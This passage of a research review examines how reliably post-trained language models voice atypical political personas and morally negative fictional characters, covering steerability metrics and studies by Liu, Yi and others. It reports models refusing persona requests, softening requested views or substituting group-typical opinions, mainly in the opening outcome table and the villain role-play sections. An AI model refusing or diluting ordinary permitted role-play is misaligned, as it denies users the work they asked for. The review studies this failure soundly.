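# How well can aligned language models voice atypical and objectionable viewpoints?

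## What does it mean to steer a model toward a viewpoint?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. A persona prompt describes a person and asks the model to answer as that person. Social scientists use persona prompts to try out survey questions on simulated respondents, and novelists and game designers use them to voice their characters. The answers are useful only if they match what the person would say. Models do this less reliably when the person's opinions are unusual for their social group, or when the developer trained the model to avoid the person's opinions or traits. The model may then give the group's usual opinion, soften the requested one, or decline to answer.

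A political liberal in the United States may support higher military spending. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) use this example in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, where they gave models the stance that "the size of America's military should be greatly increased". Mixed views like this are common. Liu and colleagues calculated from a Pew Research Center survey that 44.5% of Americans who identify as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

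Suppose the model has to write one sentence on the defense budget in this liberal's voice. The answers below are invented.

| Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|
| Success | "I'm a liberal and I want a much bigger military, because our allies can't hold off an invasion alone." |
| Substitution | "As a liberal, I'd move money out of the Pentagon and into schools and health care." |
| Softening | "A modest increase might be reasonable, as long as diplomacy always comes first." |
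| Refusal | "As an AI, I don't take positions on political questions such as military spending." |

Substitution means giving the group's typical view in place of the requested one. It is easy to miss because the sentence is fluent and sounds like something a liberal would say, so only a reader who knows the prompt can see the mistake. Softening means expressing the requested view in a weaker, more hedged or more polite way than the person would, so whether an answer is soft depends on the person. A liberal with mixed feelings about the Pentagon might well say the sentence in the table, and it would be a success for that persona. Refusals are easier to see than either of these failures, so a researcher can count them.

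### How a base model becomes an assistant

A base model has learned only to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the fragment "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model, gives Bush's name and his dates in office and stops. When a base model receives a persona prompt, it writes text that might plausibly follow the description in a document, which could be the person's opinion or more biography.

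Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to match example answers to instructions, word by word. The model learns the question-and-answer format, so it replies to a persona prompt instead of continuing the biography.

Preference training comes next and uses judgments of which answer is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, their judgments train a separate reward model to score answers, and further training pushes the assistant toward higher-scoring answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and called the result InstructGPT. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) names GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among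 the later models that benefited from it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers but trains the assistant on them without a separate reward model.

SFT gives the model one answer to copy, while RLHF, as Lambert explains, uses judgments of whole responses and also teaches the model which kinds of response to avoid. Much of what RLHF teaches is style, such as warmth, tone and layout, and developers used it early on to make models harmless as well as helpful. Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. That stage is less directly relevant to personas, because the way a hawkish liberal talks can't be checked against a correct answer.

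Preference training could make a model better or worse at speaking as the hawkish liberal. If the people who compare answers tend to like balanced, courteous ones, training will push the model toward balance even when it is prompted to be partisan. But the same training also makes models better at following instructions. The InstructGPT models followed explicit constraints more reliably than GPT-3 did, and "speak as a liberal who wants a larger military" is an explicit constraint. Which effect is stronger has to be tested, and the result depends partly on how researchers measure success.

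### Steerability as a score

Steerability is how reliably a prompt moves the model's output to the requested viewpoint. The simplest way to turn it into a number is a fraction:

$$\text{steerability} = \frac{\text{outputs that express the target stance}}{\text{all outputs}}$$

Liu and colleagues sampled 50 statements per persona from each model. For each statement, they gave GPT-4 the target stance and its opposite and asked which the statement was more likely to support. Suppose the target stance is a larger military, and 38 of the liberal persona's 50 statements favor it, 7 favor cuts and 5 are refusals. The score is 38/50, or 76%. Excluding the refusals gives 38/45, or about 84%, so scores from different experiments are comparable only if the experiments treat refusals the same way.

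The fraction also doesn't measure how strongly an answer expresses the viewpoint. The softened answer in the table leans toward more spending, so a judge who must pick a side will probably count it as a full success. In a similar case, a real statement about immigration supported letting undocumented immigrants stay and become citizens, but only after a rigorous background check and a significant fine. GPT-4 assigned it to the supporter of a path to citizenship, while human annotators thought it more likely to come from someone who wanted stronger enforcement. A high score is therefore much better evidence against frequent substitution than against softening.

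### Measuring the shift from the default

If the model already favored military spending, the prompt may have contributed little to a score of 76%. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how far the model moves from its default behavior. They put a few statements of principle into the prompt, all from one side of a trait such as agreeableness. Then they ask the model whether it would say other statements about the same trait, and compare its yes/no answers with those it gives without the principles.

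Their index for steering in the positive direction is

$$\gamma^{+} = \frac{W(p,\hat p^{+}) - W(p_k,\hat p^{+})}{W(\hat p^{+},\hat p^{-})}$$

Here $p$ is the default profile (an estimate of how likely the model is to answer in the trait's direction), $p_k$ is the profile when the prompt includes $k$ statements of principle, and $\hat p^{+}$ and $\hat p^{-}$ are the profiles of models that always answer in the trait's direction and always answer against it. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The index runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when the prompt moves the model opposite to the intended direction.

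If each profile is a single number, a model that favors military spending 30% of the time by default and 76% of the time as the hawkish liberal has an index of (0.70 − 0.24)/1 = 0.46. A model that starts at 70% and also ends at 76% has an index of (0.30 − 0.24)/1 = 0.06. Both models have the same score under the simple fraction, but the second had little room to move. Miehling and colleagues call this room the steering capacity.

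The six small models in the benchmark were also harder to steer in some directions than in others, and moved more easily away from the traits than toward them. With one statement in the prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct shifted by an average of 0.22 toward a trait and 0.56 away from it.

One prompt can move a model further from its default than another does, yet leave it further from the target viewpoint. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a series of political personas and a 70-item questionnaire with fixed answer options. On scales of 0 to 100, the most extreme economic-right persona moved the models an average of 52 points from their defaults, while the most extreme economic-left persona moved them 38. Yet the left persona brought them closer to its target,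 7.9 points away compared with 11.5 for the right persona. Six of the seven models started on the economic left, so they had further to move to reach the right-wing target. Measuring only movement would therefore suggest that the models follow right-wing prompts better.

If the goal is to imitate a particular person faithfully, where the model's answers end up matters more than how far the prompt shifted them, though the shift better measures how much the prompt contributed.

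### Side effects

A model can also reach the requested stance but make other, unrequested changes. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, studied this with text rewriting, where a program can measure attributes such as length and reading difficulty. They treat the source text, the requested text and the model's output as points in a space with one axis per attribute. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the request and the output, which they break into two parts. Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot along the requested direction, divided by the distance requested. Orthogonality is the movement perpendicular to that direction, divided by the distance the text moved.

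The same geometry can describe opinions. Suppose the prompt asks for a move of 0.4 toward military spending and no change on immigration, and the model's answers move 0.3 toward military spending and 0.4 toward closed borders. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. A model that softens a viewpoint undershoots the requested move in this way. The total movement is 0.5, so orthogonality is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A judge who looks only at the military question would count these answers as successes, even though the simulated liberal now also expresses a conservative's views on immigration.

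In the rewriting experiments, side effects were large in every model family, and using larger models did little to reduce them. When Chang and colleagues asked for text that was harder to read, the models also made it more formal. Steering was less accurate when requests went against this pattern. For Llama 3.3 70B, the median steering error was 0.535 when the request paired harder with less formal or easier with more formal, and 0.404 when the two attributes moved together. Asking for a liberal who wants a larger military similarly combines two traits that usually don't occur together. This suggests that models may also have trouble with such requests, though reading difficulty is very different from political opinion.

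Bućan and colleagues observed a political version of this. In a follow-up test, their personas stated positions on economics and government authority but not on social questions. All seven models still scored in the traditional half of the social scale when given the persona that was both authoritarian and economically right-wing. Some of this may come from the questionnaire, whose items can mix the scales. It may also be a sensible guess, because many people with those positions are traditionalists, but the guess is wrong when the prompt describes someone who isn't.

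### Default opinion, reach and variety

Three properties of a model are easy to confuse: the opinion it gives when it isn't asked to adopt a persona, the opinions it can voice on request, and the variety among its answers.

A model's default opinion is a poor guide to which views it can voice. Liu and colleagues asked their models the original survey questions and found that the models were easier to steer toward the side they had picked in 51.5% of cases, which is close to chance. Miehling and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct whether it often starts arguments. Without a persona, it replied that it was a digital assistant without personal opinions. With one added principle about ignoring other people's needs, it answered, "Yeah! I love to stir the pot". Audits that place each model at one point on a political map measure its default opinions, so they don't show how well it could play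 someone far from that point.

Variety is another separate property. A model could score 100% with 50 statements for the hawkish liberal that all say deterrence keeps the peace. Actual liberals of this kind would also bring up Ukraine, shipyard jobs or a sister in the Navy. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) distinguish these properties more finely. They define in-context steerability as using new information in the prompt to override what the model would otherwise say. They test it by showing a model some of a person's earlier answers and checking how much probability it gives to that person's next one. Coverage is the range of acceptable outputs a model produces over many attempts. They measure it by drawing 100 outputs and counting the distinct valid ones, so a model whose 95 valid outputs repeat the same ten sentences scores 10.

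Sorensen and colleagues also define distributional alignment as a match between the spread of a model's answers and the spread in a population. If a fifth of liberals wanted a larger military, a panel of 100 simulated liberals should contain about 20 who do. A panel with 50 would be varied but would still misrepresent liberals. They report that current post-training can reduce all three properties.

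### Unusual views and disfavored views

The hawkish liberal is an incongruous persona, meaning that belonging to the demographic group makes the stance less likely. A congruous persona has a stance that is more common in its own group than in the contrasting group, even if most of its own group doesn't share it. For example, if 40% of liberals and 20% of conservatives held some opinion, a liberal who held it would be congruous.

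In this report, an objectionable viewpoint is a view or disposition that post-training teaches the model not to express as its own, whatever the view's merits. It is harder to establish that a view is objectionable in this sense than that it is atypical. A survey can show that a stance is rare among liberals, but developers publish only part of what their training discourages, and outsiders often have to infer the rest from the model's behavior. That inference can become circular. If the only evidence that a view is objectionable is that models voice it badly, then calling it objectionable doesn't explain why they voice it badly.

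A persona can have either property without the other. The hawkish liberal is incongruous, but models have little trouble expressing the hawkish stance on its own. When Liu and colleagues gave that stance to a persona with no political label, Llama 2 models with RLHF expressed it in 96% of statements. A liberal who supports a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants has neither property.

A conservative who believes that legal same-sex marriage is very bad for society is a congruous persona, but the view is plausibly objectionable. With no political label attached, the same RLHF models expressed it in only 76.8% of statements. Related models trained with SFT alone also scored 76.8%, so the low figure alone does not show that preference training was the cause. A liberal with the same belief is probably both incongruous and objectionable. If a model fails to voice that liberal, a researcher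 would also have to test the conservative to tell whether the group label or the belief was the obstacle.

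## Do models fail at people whose views are unusual for their group?

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested whether a political label makes models worse at voicing an opinion that is unusual for that group. They used 60 opinions, keeping each one fixed while changing the label. For example, they asked each model to speak as a liberal who wants a much larger military, as a conservative who wants the same thing, and as someone with that opinion and no political label. On average, every model did worse when the label and the opinion clashed. Those models are several generations old, and later researchers have changed the task instead of repeating it, so the size of the problem in current models is uncertain.

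### The 2024 experiment

The opinions came from the American Trends Panel, a recurring survey by the Pew Research Center. Liu and colleagues used three pairs of groups: liberals and conservatives, white and black Americans, and men and women. For each pair, they picked twenty relevant stances on which the two groups differed sharply. They kept only stances that 25% to 75% of respondents held and that at least 5% of each group held, so the incongruous personas represent a meaningful number of real people. One is a white person who thinks black Americans are not at all likely ever to have equal rights with whites, a view less common among white respondents than among black ones.

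Each stance appeared in five prompts. One had no group label, and each of the two groups had two, one with the label first and one with the stance first. Each of the seven models generated 50 statements per prompt, for a total of 105,000 statements across the 60 stances. Because every stance was paired with both labels, a stance that is hard to voice lowers both the congruous and incongruous scores.

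The seven models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, two sizes of Meta's Llama 2-Chat, and four versions of Tülu 2, which starts from the same Llama 2 base models. Meta trained Llama 2-Chat with RLHF. Two of the Tülu models had SFT only and two had DPO. The Llama and Tülu models had either 7 billion (7B) or 70 billion (70B) parameters, the numbers that a model learns.

GPT-4 judged which side each statement supported. To check its labels, Liu and colleagues had crowdworkers label 1,200 statements. Measured against the human labels, GPT-4's had an F1 score of 96.3%. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive labels that are right with the share of true positives it finds. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.808 out of 1.

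The human check of GPT-4's labels has weaknesses. Crowdworkers had to justify a label only when it differed from GPT-4's, so agreeing was less work. The sample also left out the two SFT models because their statements were sometimes off topic, so those models' scores rely on GPT-4 labels that Liu and colleagues did not check. Agreement was lowest on the path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, where F1 was 87.6%.

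### The size of the gap

The scores below are averages over the seven models, in percent.

| Topic | Stance only | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 | 16.6 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 | 7.9 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 | 4.7 |

The study's headline figure, that models are 9.7% less steerable toward incongruous personas, is the mean of these three gaps, so it is in percentage points. The relative drop from the congruous score is about 11%.

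Adding a group label to the stance made almost no difference when the two matched, but lowered scores by 15.7 points in politics, 8.1 in race and 5.7 in gender when they clashed. The models could usually write the opinion, but they missed it more often when the prompt also named a group that tends to disagree. Because GPT-4 had only two sides to choose from, most of the additional misses are probably cases where the model wrote the opposing opinion instead.

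Every model did worse on politically atypical personas than on typical ones. The gap ranged from 9.1 points for the 70B Tülu model with DPO to 26.2 points for the 7B Tülu model with SFT. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 100.0% on politically typical personas and 83.5% on atypical ones. Its gap on race was 1.3 points, and on gender it scored slightly higher on the atypical personas, by less than the margin of error. Even in 2024, a fairly capable model could be close to perfect on some kinds of mismatch and still fail about one time in six on political ones.

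The political result holds across many stances. The scores for the two labels differed significantly in 101 of the 140 pairings of 20 political stances with seven models. In another 16, the difference was at least 5 points but not significant. The gap was also larger for stances that divided the two groups more sharply, and the sharpness of that division accounted for about a third of the variation in the gap ($R^2 = 0.325$). One would expect this pattern if models treat the label as a hint about the person's opinion.

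The failure rate of about one in four on atypical political personas matters because nearly half of self-identified liberals and conservatives hold at least one belief typical of the other side.

### Did preference training cause it?

Liu and colleagues found that models with preference training were more steerable overall, which they attribute to better instruction following. Among the models built on Llama 2, average steerability was 81.1% with SFT, 87.8% with DPO and 90.3% with RLHF.

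These three averages match the study's scores for personas without a group label, so they don't show what happened to atypical people. Averaging the scores for labeled personas in the same way fills in the rest:

| Average steerability, % | SFT | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance only | 81.1 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Congruous persona | 82.0 | 87.4 | 89.6 |
| Incongruous persona | 71.3 | 76.8 | 79.6 |
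| Gap in points | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.0 |

The preference-trained models were better at both kinds of persona, and the gap was almost the same for all three methods.

The RLHF column is not a clean comparison, because Meta trained Llama 2-Chat on different data from the Tülu models. The Tülu models with and without DPO are a closer match. Their gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Topic | 70B, SFT | 70B, DPO | 7B, SFT | 7B, DPO |
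|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 10.7 | 9.1 | 26.2 | 24.0 |
| Race | 7.0 | 5.8 | 10.8 | 12.1 |
| Gender | 2.2 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 9.2 |

The gap didn't widen in politics, where the problem was worst. It widened slightly on gender at both model sizes, and on race it narrowed at 70B and widened at 7B. If the errors are independent, the study's confidence intervals imply a margin of roughly 3 to 4 points on each change, so none of the six changes in the gap is clearly different from zero. Scores for incongruous personas rose in all six comparisons, by 4.4 to 6.5 points.

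DPO reduced failures by a smaller proportion for incongruous personas than for congruous ones in all six comparisons. For the 7B model in politics, failures on congruous personas fell from 10.0% to 6.5% of statements, a 35% reduction, while failures on incongruous personas fell from 36.2% to 30.5%, a 16% reduction. DPO made the models better at playing atypical people, but atypical people accounted for a larger share of the remaining failures than before.

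The SFT models already had the gap, which is strong evidence that preference training isn't needed to produce it. The gap could come from SFT or from the base model's training text. Liu and colleagues didn't test a base model, so their experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Preference training did affect which stances the models voiced well. Ten of the twenty political stances are more common among liberals and ten among conservatives. Averaging the study's stance-by-stance scores for each set gives the following:

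| Average steerability, stance only, % | SFT | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stances typical of liberals | 78.4 | 84.3 | 89.4 |
| Stances typical of conservatives | 82.1 | 86.1 | 85.8 |

These scores are about six points below the averages in the study's main results, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why, so the differences between scores are more informative than the scores themselves. The RLHF models scored 11 points higher than the SFT models on liberal stances but less than 4 points higher on conservative ones. They also gained more on stances typical of women than on those typical of men. With DPO, the political gains were much closer, at about 6 points on liberal stances and 4 on conservative ones.

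The lopsided gain is mainly in Llama 2-Chat, so Meta's choice of training data could explain it as well as RLHF itself could. The lopsided gain is also a separate problem from incongruity, because it affects typical conservatives too.

### Less variety in the successful answers

The more steerable models also produced less varied statements. Liu and colleagues measured variety by turning each statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaging the distances between statements from the same prompt, so a higher score means more variety. The score was lower with DPO than with SFT, at 0.478 versus 0.535 for the 70B Tülu model and 0.431 versus 0.522 for the 7B model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most steerable model, scored 0.186. Its 50 statements for a persona usually took the correct stance but gave a narrow range of reasons for it.

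Incongruous personas produced slightly less varied statements than congruous ones (0.416 versus 0.431). They also scored lower on exaggeration, which estimates how far a statement leans toward the typical language of the group (0.114 versus 0.146). Liu and colleagues calculated both measures only on statements that GPT-4 had already accepted as expressing the requested stance, which excluded those in which a model fell back on the stereotypical opinion. The lower exaggeration score therefore may not mean that models caricature atypical people less.

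### How far the result reaches

The task was simpler than most uses of persona prompts. Each persona had two parts, the model wrote single statements, and Liu and colleagues reduced every issue to two opposing sides. In a long simulated interview, the model has to keep many more traits consistent and has many more chances to depart from the persona, so the gap could be larger there. It could also be smaller, because a long description gives the model more evidence that the person is unusual for their group.

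The two-sided scoring also doesn't test whether a successful statement sounds like the person. A statement that any conservative hawk might make counts as a success for the liberal hawk, even if nothing in it sounds liberal.

Current models follow explicit instructions much better than Llama 2 did. They may well have a smaller gap on this test, since GPT-3.5 Turbo had nearly closed that gap for race and gender. The later studies below don't repeat the test, and several use multiple-choice questions, even though a model's survey answers are a poor guide to what it can voice. In the 2024 experiment, the probability a model gave to a survey answer accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how well it could voice that answer in its own words.

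### When the prompt doesn't state the opinion

Many survey simulations give the model a person's demographics and ask it to infer the person's opinion. These simulations show how much a model relies on the group label when nothing in the prompt contradicts it.

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three US surveys. The table compares the simulated and real answers to one of these surveys, which had 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. A value of 1 means that they matched.

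| Simulated value divided by human value | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation that party accounts for | 3.2 | 4.3 | 7.6 |
| Correlation between answers on unrelated issues | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Qwen and Gemma are open models of moderate size, and GPT-6.1-Sol is a recent closed model from OpenAI. In all three, party predicted a simulated person's answers far too well. Opinions on climate and veterans' care, which are only loosely linked among real people, were too strongly linked. Members of the same party also resembled each other too closely, especially in GPT-6.1-Sol.

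OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol may perform better than these results suggest. It answered all of a persona's questions at once, at low reasoning effort, while the open models answered each question separately. Having earlier answers in context may make a model's later answers more consistent with them. Bang and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1-Sol on only this survey. But the open models showed the same distortions on all three surveys, and telling them that real people often hold mixed views did not remove the distortions.

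*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found an even larger distortion in a set of models that included two of Anthropic's Claude models. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, political views account for about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60 to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% among real people and up to 67% in the models.

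Models sometimes ignore demographic labels, though. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025), on half of the questions tested, models generated claims that agreed with the survey question whatever the person's demographics. When a person's sex and education pointed toward different answers, the models failed to weigh the two. The paper argues that RLHF limits a model's ability to simulate people who depart from widely accepted moral norms. Testing this would require comparing models with and without RLHF, and the matched Tülu models offer little support for it when the prompt states the opinion.

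These errors differ from the one Liu and colleagues measured. If a prompt says only that a person is liberal, it is reasonable to guess that they oppose more military spending. The error is that nearly every simulated liberal in a panel gives this answer, so the hawkish minority disappears. In the 2024 experiment, the prompt stated the person's opinion and the model contradicted it. Evidence that current models make the panel error doesn't show that they still contradict the prompt.

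### Traits that come along with a label

Persona labels also bring in traits that the prompt didn't specify. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave personas to five open models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 3B to 70B parameters. The personas came from four categories: mood, occupation, personality and political position. In each persona, the models answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and took part in short conversations. GPT-4o then labeled the open-ended texts for traits in all four categories, including those the prompt hadn't mentioned. Its labels agreed moderately well with human ones on 100 examples (Cohen's kappa was 0.68).

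Reusens and colleagues measured consistency with normalized entropy:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_{x \in X} P(x)\log P(x)}{\log |X|}$$

$X$ is the set of possible labels, such as left and right, and $P(x)$ is the share of outputs with label $x$. The value is 0 if every output has the same label and 1 if the outputs are spread evenly across the labels. A few deviations raise the value sharply, so a persona that comes across as left-wing in nine outputs and right-wing in one scores 0.47.

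When the prompt gave Llama 3.3 70B only an occupation, the entropy was 0.05 for mood and 0.16 for personality, so the model gave each occupation a steady temperament that the prompt had left open. Personality entropy was higher, at 0.27, when the prompt specified a personality, and all five models showed the same pattern. This is partly because the specified personalities included antagonistic and careless ones, which the models had difficulty playing consistently. The steadiness of the occupational personas may therefore reflect a model's default pleasantness as much as a stereotype about the job. Reusens and colleagues name both stereotypes and model defaults as sources.

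Political personas were the least consistent of the four categories in every model, with entropy between 0.36 and 0.70. Many of the prompts asked about work, family or television, and an answer with no visible politics counted as a random one, so these scores don't mean that the models kept changing sides.

Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a faithful persona, since a model that played the hawkish liberal as a dove in every task would get a perfect score of 0. The experiment shows that a label can lead a model to consistently add traits the prompt didn't request, but it doesn't test whether an explicit description can override them. Bućan and colleagues saw a similar effect in stronger models, which gave traditional social views to personas with no stated social positions.

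### Later comparisons of typical and atypical personas

*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) is the later study closest to the 2024 experiment. It also used Pew data and compared congruous with incongruous personas, but it defined a persona as incongruous if the person's answer differed from the most common one in the group. Under this broader definition, 60.7% of its 9,106 cases were incongruous.

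They asked three small open models to choose the person's answer to multiple-choice questions. Before any additional training, the results were:

| Accuracy, % | Congruous | Incongruous | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6 | 28.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.3 | 27.8 | 1.5 |
| Mistral 8B | 28.5 | 26.8 | 1.7 |

Accuracy was so low that a gap between typical and atypical people had little room to appear, so this result is weak evidence that models represent atypical people well. The example questions offer four options, including a refusal, so random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. On the political questions, all three models scored exactly 13.8%, which could happen if each chose the same option for everyone. A model that did this would be ignoring the persona, so it couldn't do worse on unusual ones. The basic prompt also gave only details such as ideology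 and income, so the models had to guess a persona's unusual opinions.

Chu and colleagues then trained the models with a method designed to keep atypical traits. Accuracy rose to between 36% and 41% for Qwen and Mistral, and the gaps grew to 3.3 and 2.4 points. (The trained Llama model's scores differ between two of the paper's tables.) So even models trained specifically for this problem had a small gap, although the test doesn't measure how well they express a stated opinion in their own words.

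*NepPlural* (Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina, 2026) tested open-ended writing by three recent commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash). The personas came from Nepali online debates about young people leaving the country to work abroad. Each had four traits: a position on migration, a main motive, a value orientation and an emotional tone. Human judges found that the models expressed individual traits 59 to 77% of the time, but the full persona only 33% of the time.

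The drop could have happened even if the traits didn't interfere with each other. If each of four traits independently came out right 70% of the time, all four would be right only 24% of the time. Errors compound this way in any detailed persona, typical or not.

Nyachhyon and colleagues detected no difference between personas with Western values and personas with Nepali collectivist values. This comparison doesn't test whether a persona's views are unusual for its group, since a collectivist persona may be quite typical in Nepal. The test was also small (108 generated texts). If half the texts came from each kind of persona and about a third succeeded, the margin of error on the difference would be around 18 percentage points, too wide to detect a gap as large as the political gap reported in 2024.

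## Do models fail at selfish, deceitful and cruel characters?

Most of the atypical personas above hold opinions that many ordinary people share. Fictional villains, however, lie, exploit people or enjoy hurting them, and developers directly discourage these traits when they train assistants to be honest, helpful and considerate. Models portray such characters less faithfully on average, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the test, and the best evidence that preference training widens it comes from a single model family.

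### The Moral RolePlay benchmark

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested models on 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to assign the levels and to label each character with traits from a fixed list. Each model received a character profile, a scene and an instruction to play the character as an expert actor, and then continued the scene. The results below are averages over 18 model versions, counting a model's reasoning and non-reasoning modes separately.

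| Level | Characters | Negative traits per character | Mean fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 0.01 | 3.21 |
| 2 | Flawed but good people | 0.4 | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists, who put their own interests first | 2.6 | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 4.7 | 2.62 |

Character fidelity is how closely the generated speech and action match the character's profile. Yi and colleagues had language models act as judges, listing each inconsistency with the profile and rating its severity from 1 to 5. The score for a character is

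$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the sum of the severity ratings, $D_m$ is the highest single rating, and $T$ is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates characters with more lines, who have more chances to slip.

Suppose a character speaks four times and the judge finds one inconsistency of severity 4. The score is 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 3.2, almost exactly the average for moral paragons. If the severity were 5, the score would be 5 − 2.5 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.6, about the average for villains. The gap between the best and worst levels therefore equals roughly one extra point of severity per character, so models play villains noticeably worse than moral paragons but don't fail completely.

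Scores fell most between level 2 and the egoists of level 3, by 0.43 points. They fell by only 0.09 points between the egoists and the outright villains of level 4, even though each step adds about two negative traits per character. Yi and colleagues list the drop from level 2 to level 3 for eleven model versions, and it ranged from 0.24 to 0.65 points.

The biggest drop comes at the egoists, who don't have to hurt anyone. If models mainly avoided depicting harm, one would expect it at the villains instead. The pattern fits better with Yi and colleagues' suggestion that models have trouble putting aside a helpful, cooperative manner. But the four levels also contain different people in different scenes, so something other than selfishness could make the egoists harder to play.

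Scores were nearly the same whether the prompt used "you are" or "you are playing the role of" to introduce the character, and the largest drop occurred in the same place with both wordings.

### When scheming turned into shouting

One scene pairs two fantasy rulers. Maeve is a queen who gets her way through charm and deception, and she wants to enter the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. In the original story, she tries to seduce him by taking on the appearance of other women, and he turns her down.

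Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 wrote this as a shouting match. Maeve called Erawan an "arrogant fool", and he shoved her and threatened to send her back "in pieces". GLM-4.6, a Chinese model with the highest villain score in the study, wrote a wary conversation in which Maeve looked for weaknesses and Erawan revealed little.

The judge deducted 16 severity points from Claude's scene and 8 from GLM's. Claude lost only 7 of those points for rage and violence. It lost the other 9 because its characters gave away secrets, when Maeve offered the location of a key and Erawan talked about his brother. If Maeve spoke four times in each scene, her score would be 1.1 in Claude's version and 3.2 in GLM's.

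Claude's version made the characters more hostile, so it comes closer to replacing a specific villain with a stock one than to softening the original. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages deceptive language more strongly than generic aggression. A simpler possible explanation is that scheming is hard to write, because the writer has to track what each character knows and wants to hide. Yi and colleagues chose this scene as an illustration, and one scene isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

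Letting models reason before writing doesn't seem to improve their villains, which suggests that plotting may not be the main obstacle. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the shouting match with reasoning turned on. Yi and colleagues compared seven models with and without explicit reasoning, and the average villain score was 2.59 without it and 2.57 with it. With reasoning, three models scored slightly higher on villains and four scored slightly lower. Average scores fell by 0.05 points for both egoists and flawed-but-good characters, and stayed the same for paragons.

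### Does safety training explain the drop?

Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety alignment, the part of post-training that teaches a model to avoid harmful behavior. They didn't compare any model before and after this training, so they infer its effect from which traits and which models did worst.

The trait results are mixed. Negative traits had an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains, "Hypocritical" and "Deceitful" had penalties of 3.55 and 3.54, as one would expect if honesty training interfered with the portrayals.

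Loyalty doesn't fit this explanation, since safety training gives no obvious reason for a model to avoid it. Averaged over all the characters with each trait, the penalty was 3.47 for "Loyal", the highest of the ten most common traits, compared with 3.46 for "Selfish", 3.40 for "Manipulative" and 3.35 for "Cruel". Loyal henchmen don't account for this, because even the loyal moral paragons had a higher penalty (3.43) than the cruel villains (3.33). Loyalty may be hard to play because it depends on a history with other characters that a short profile leaves out, and the same could be true of manipulation.

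Trait labels also poorly distinguish the hardest villains from the easiest. All five villains with the highest penalties are cruel, but so are three of the five with the lowest. Four of the five hardest and three of the five easiest are manipulative.

The ranking of models is only modest evidence that alignment makes models worse at playing villains. Yi and colleagues describe the Claude models as highly aligned and note that they rank much lower on villains than on Arena, a leaderboard where users vote on chatbot answers. But Claude Opus 4.1 scored 3.20 to 3.23 on moral paragons, which is about average for the study. Its low position on villains relative to Arena may mostly show that a popular chatbot can be average at role-play in general.

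Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had the lowest villain score (2.33), followed by DeepSeek-V3 (2.41). Yi and colleagues don't single out either as highly aligned. Claude Opus 4.1 without reasoning came next at 2.48, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tenth of the 18 versions.

A fairer test is how much each model's score drops from paragons to villains. Of the seven models with scores for both reasoning modes, the two Claude models lost about 0.7 points on average and four others lost about 0.6. Yi and colleagues would predict a difference in this direction. However, xAI's Grok 4 Fast also lost about 0.7, and nobody outside the companies knows how much safety training each model received.

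### Matched profiles

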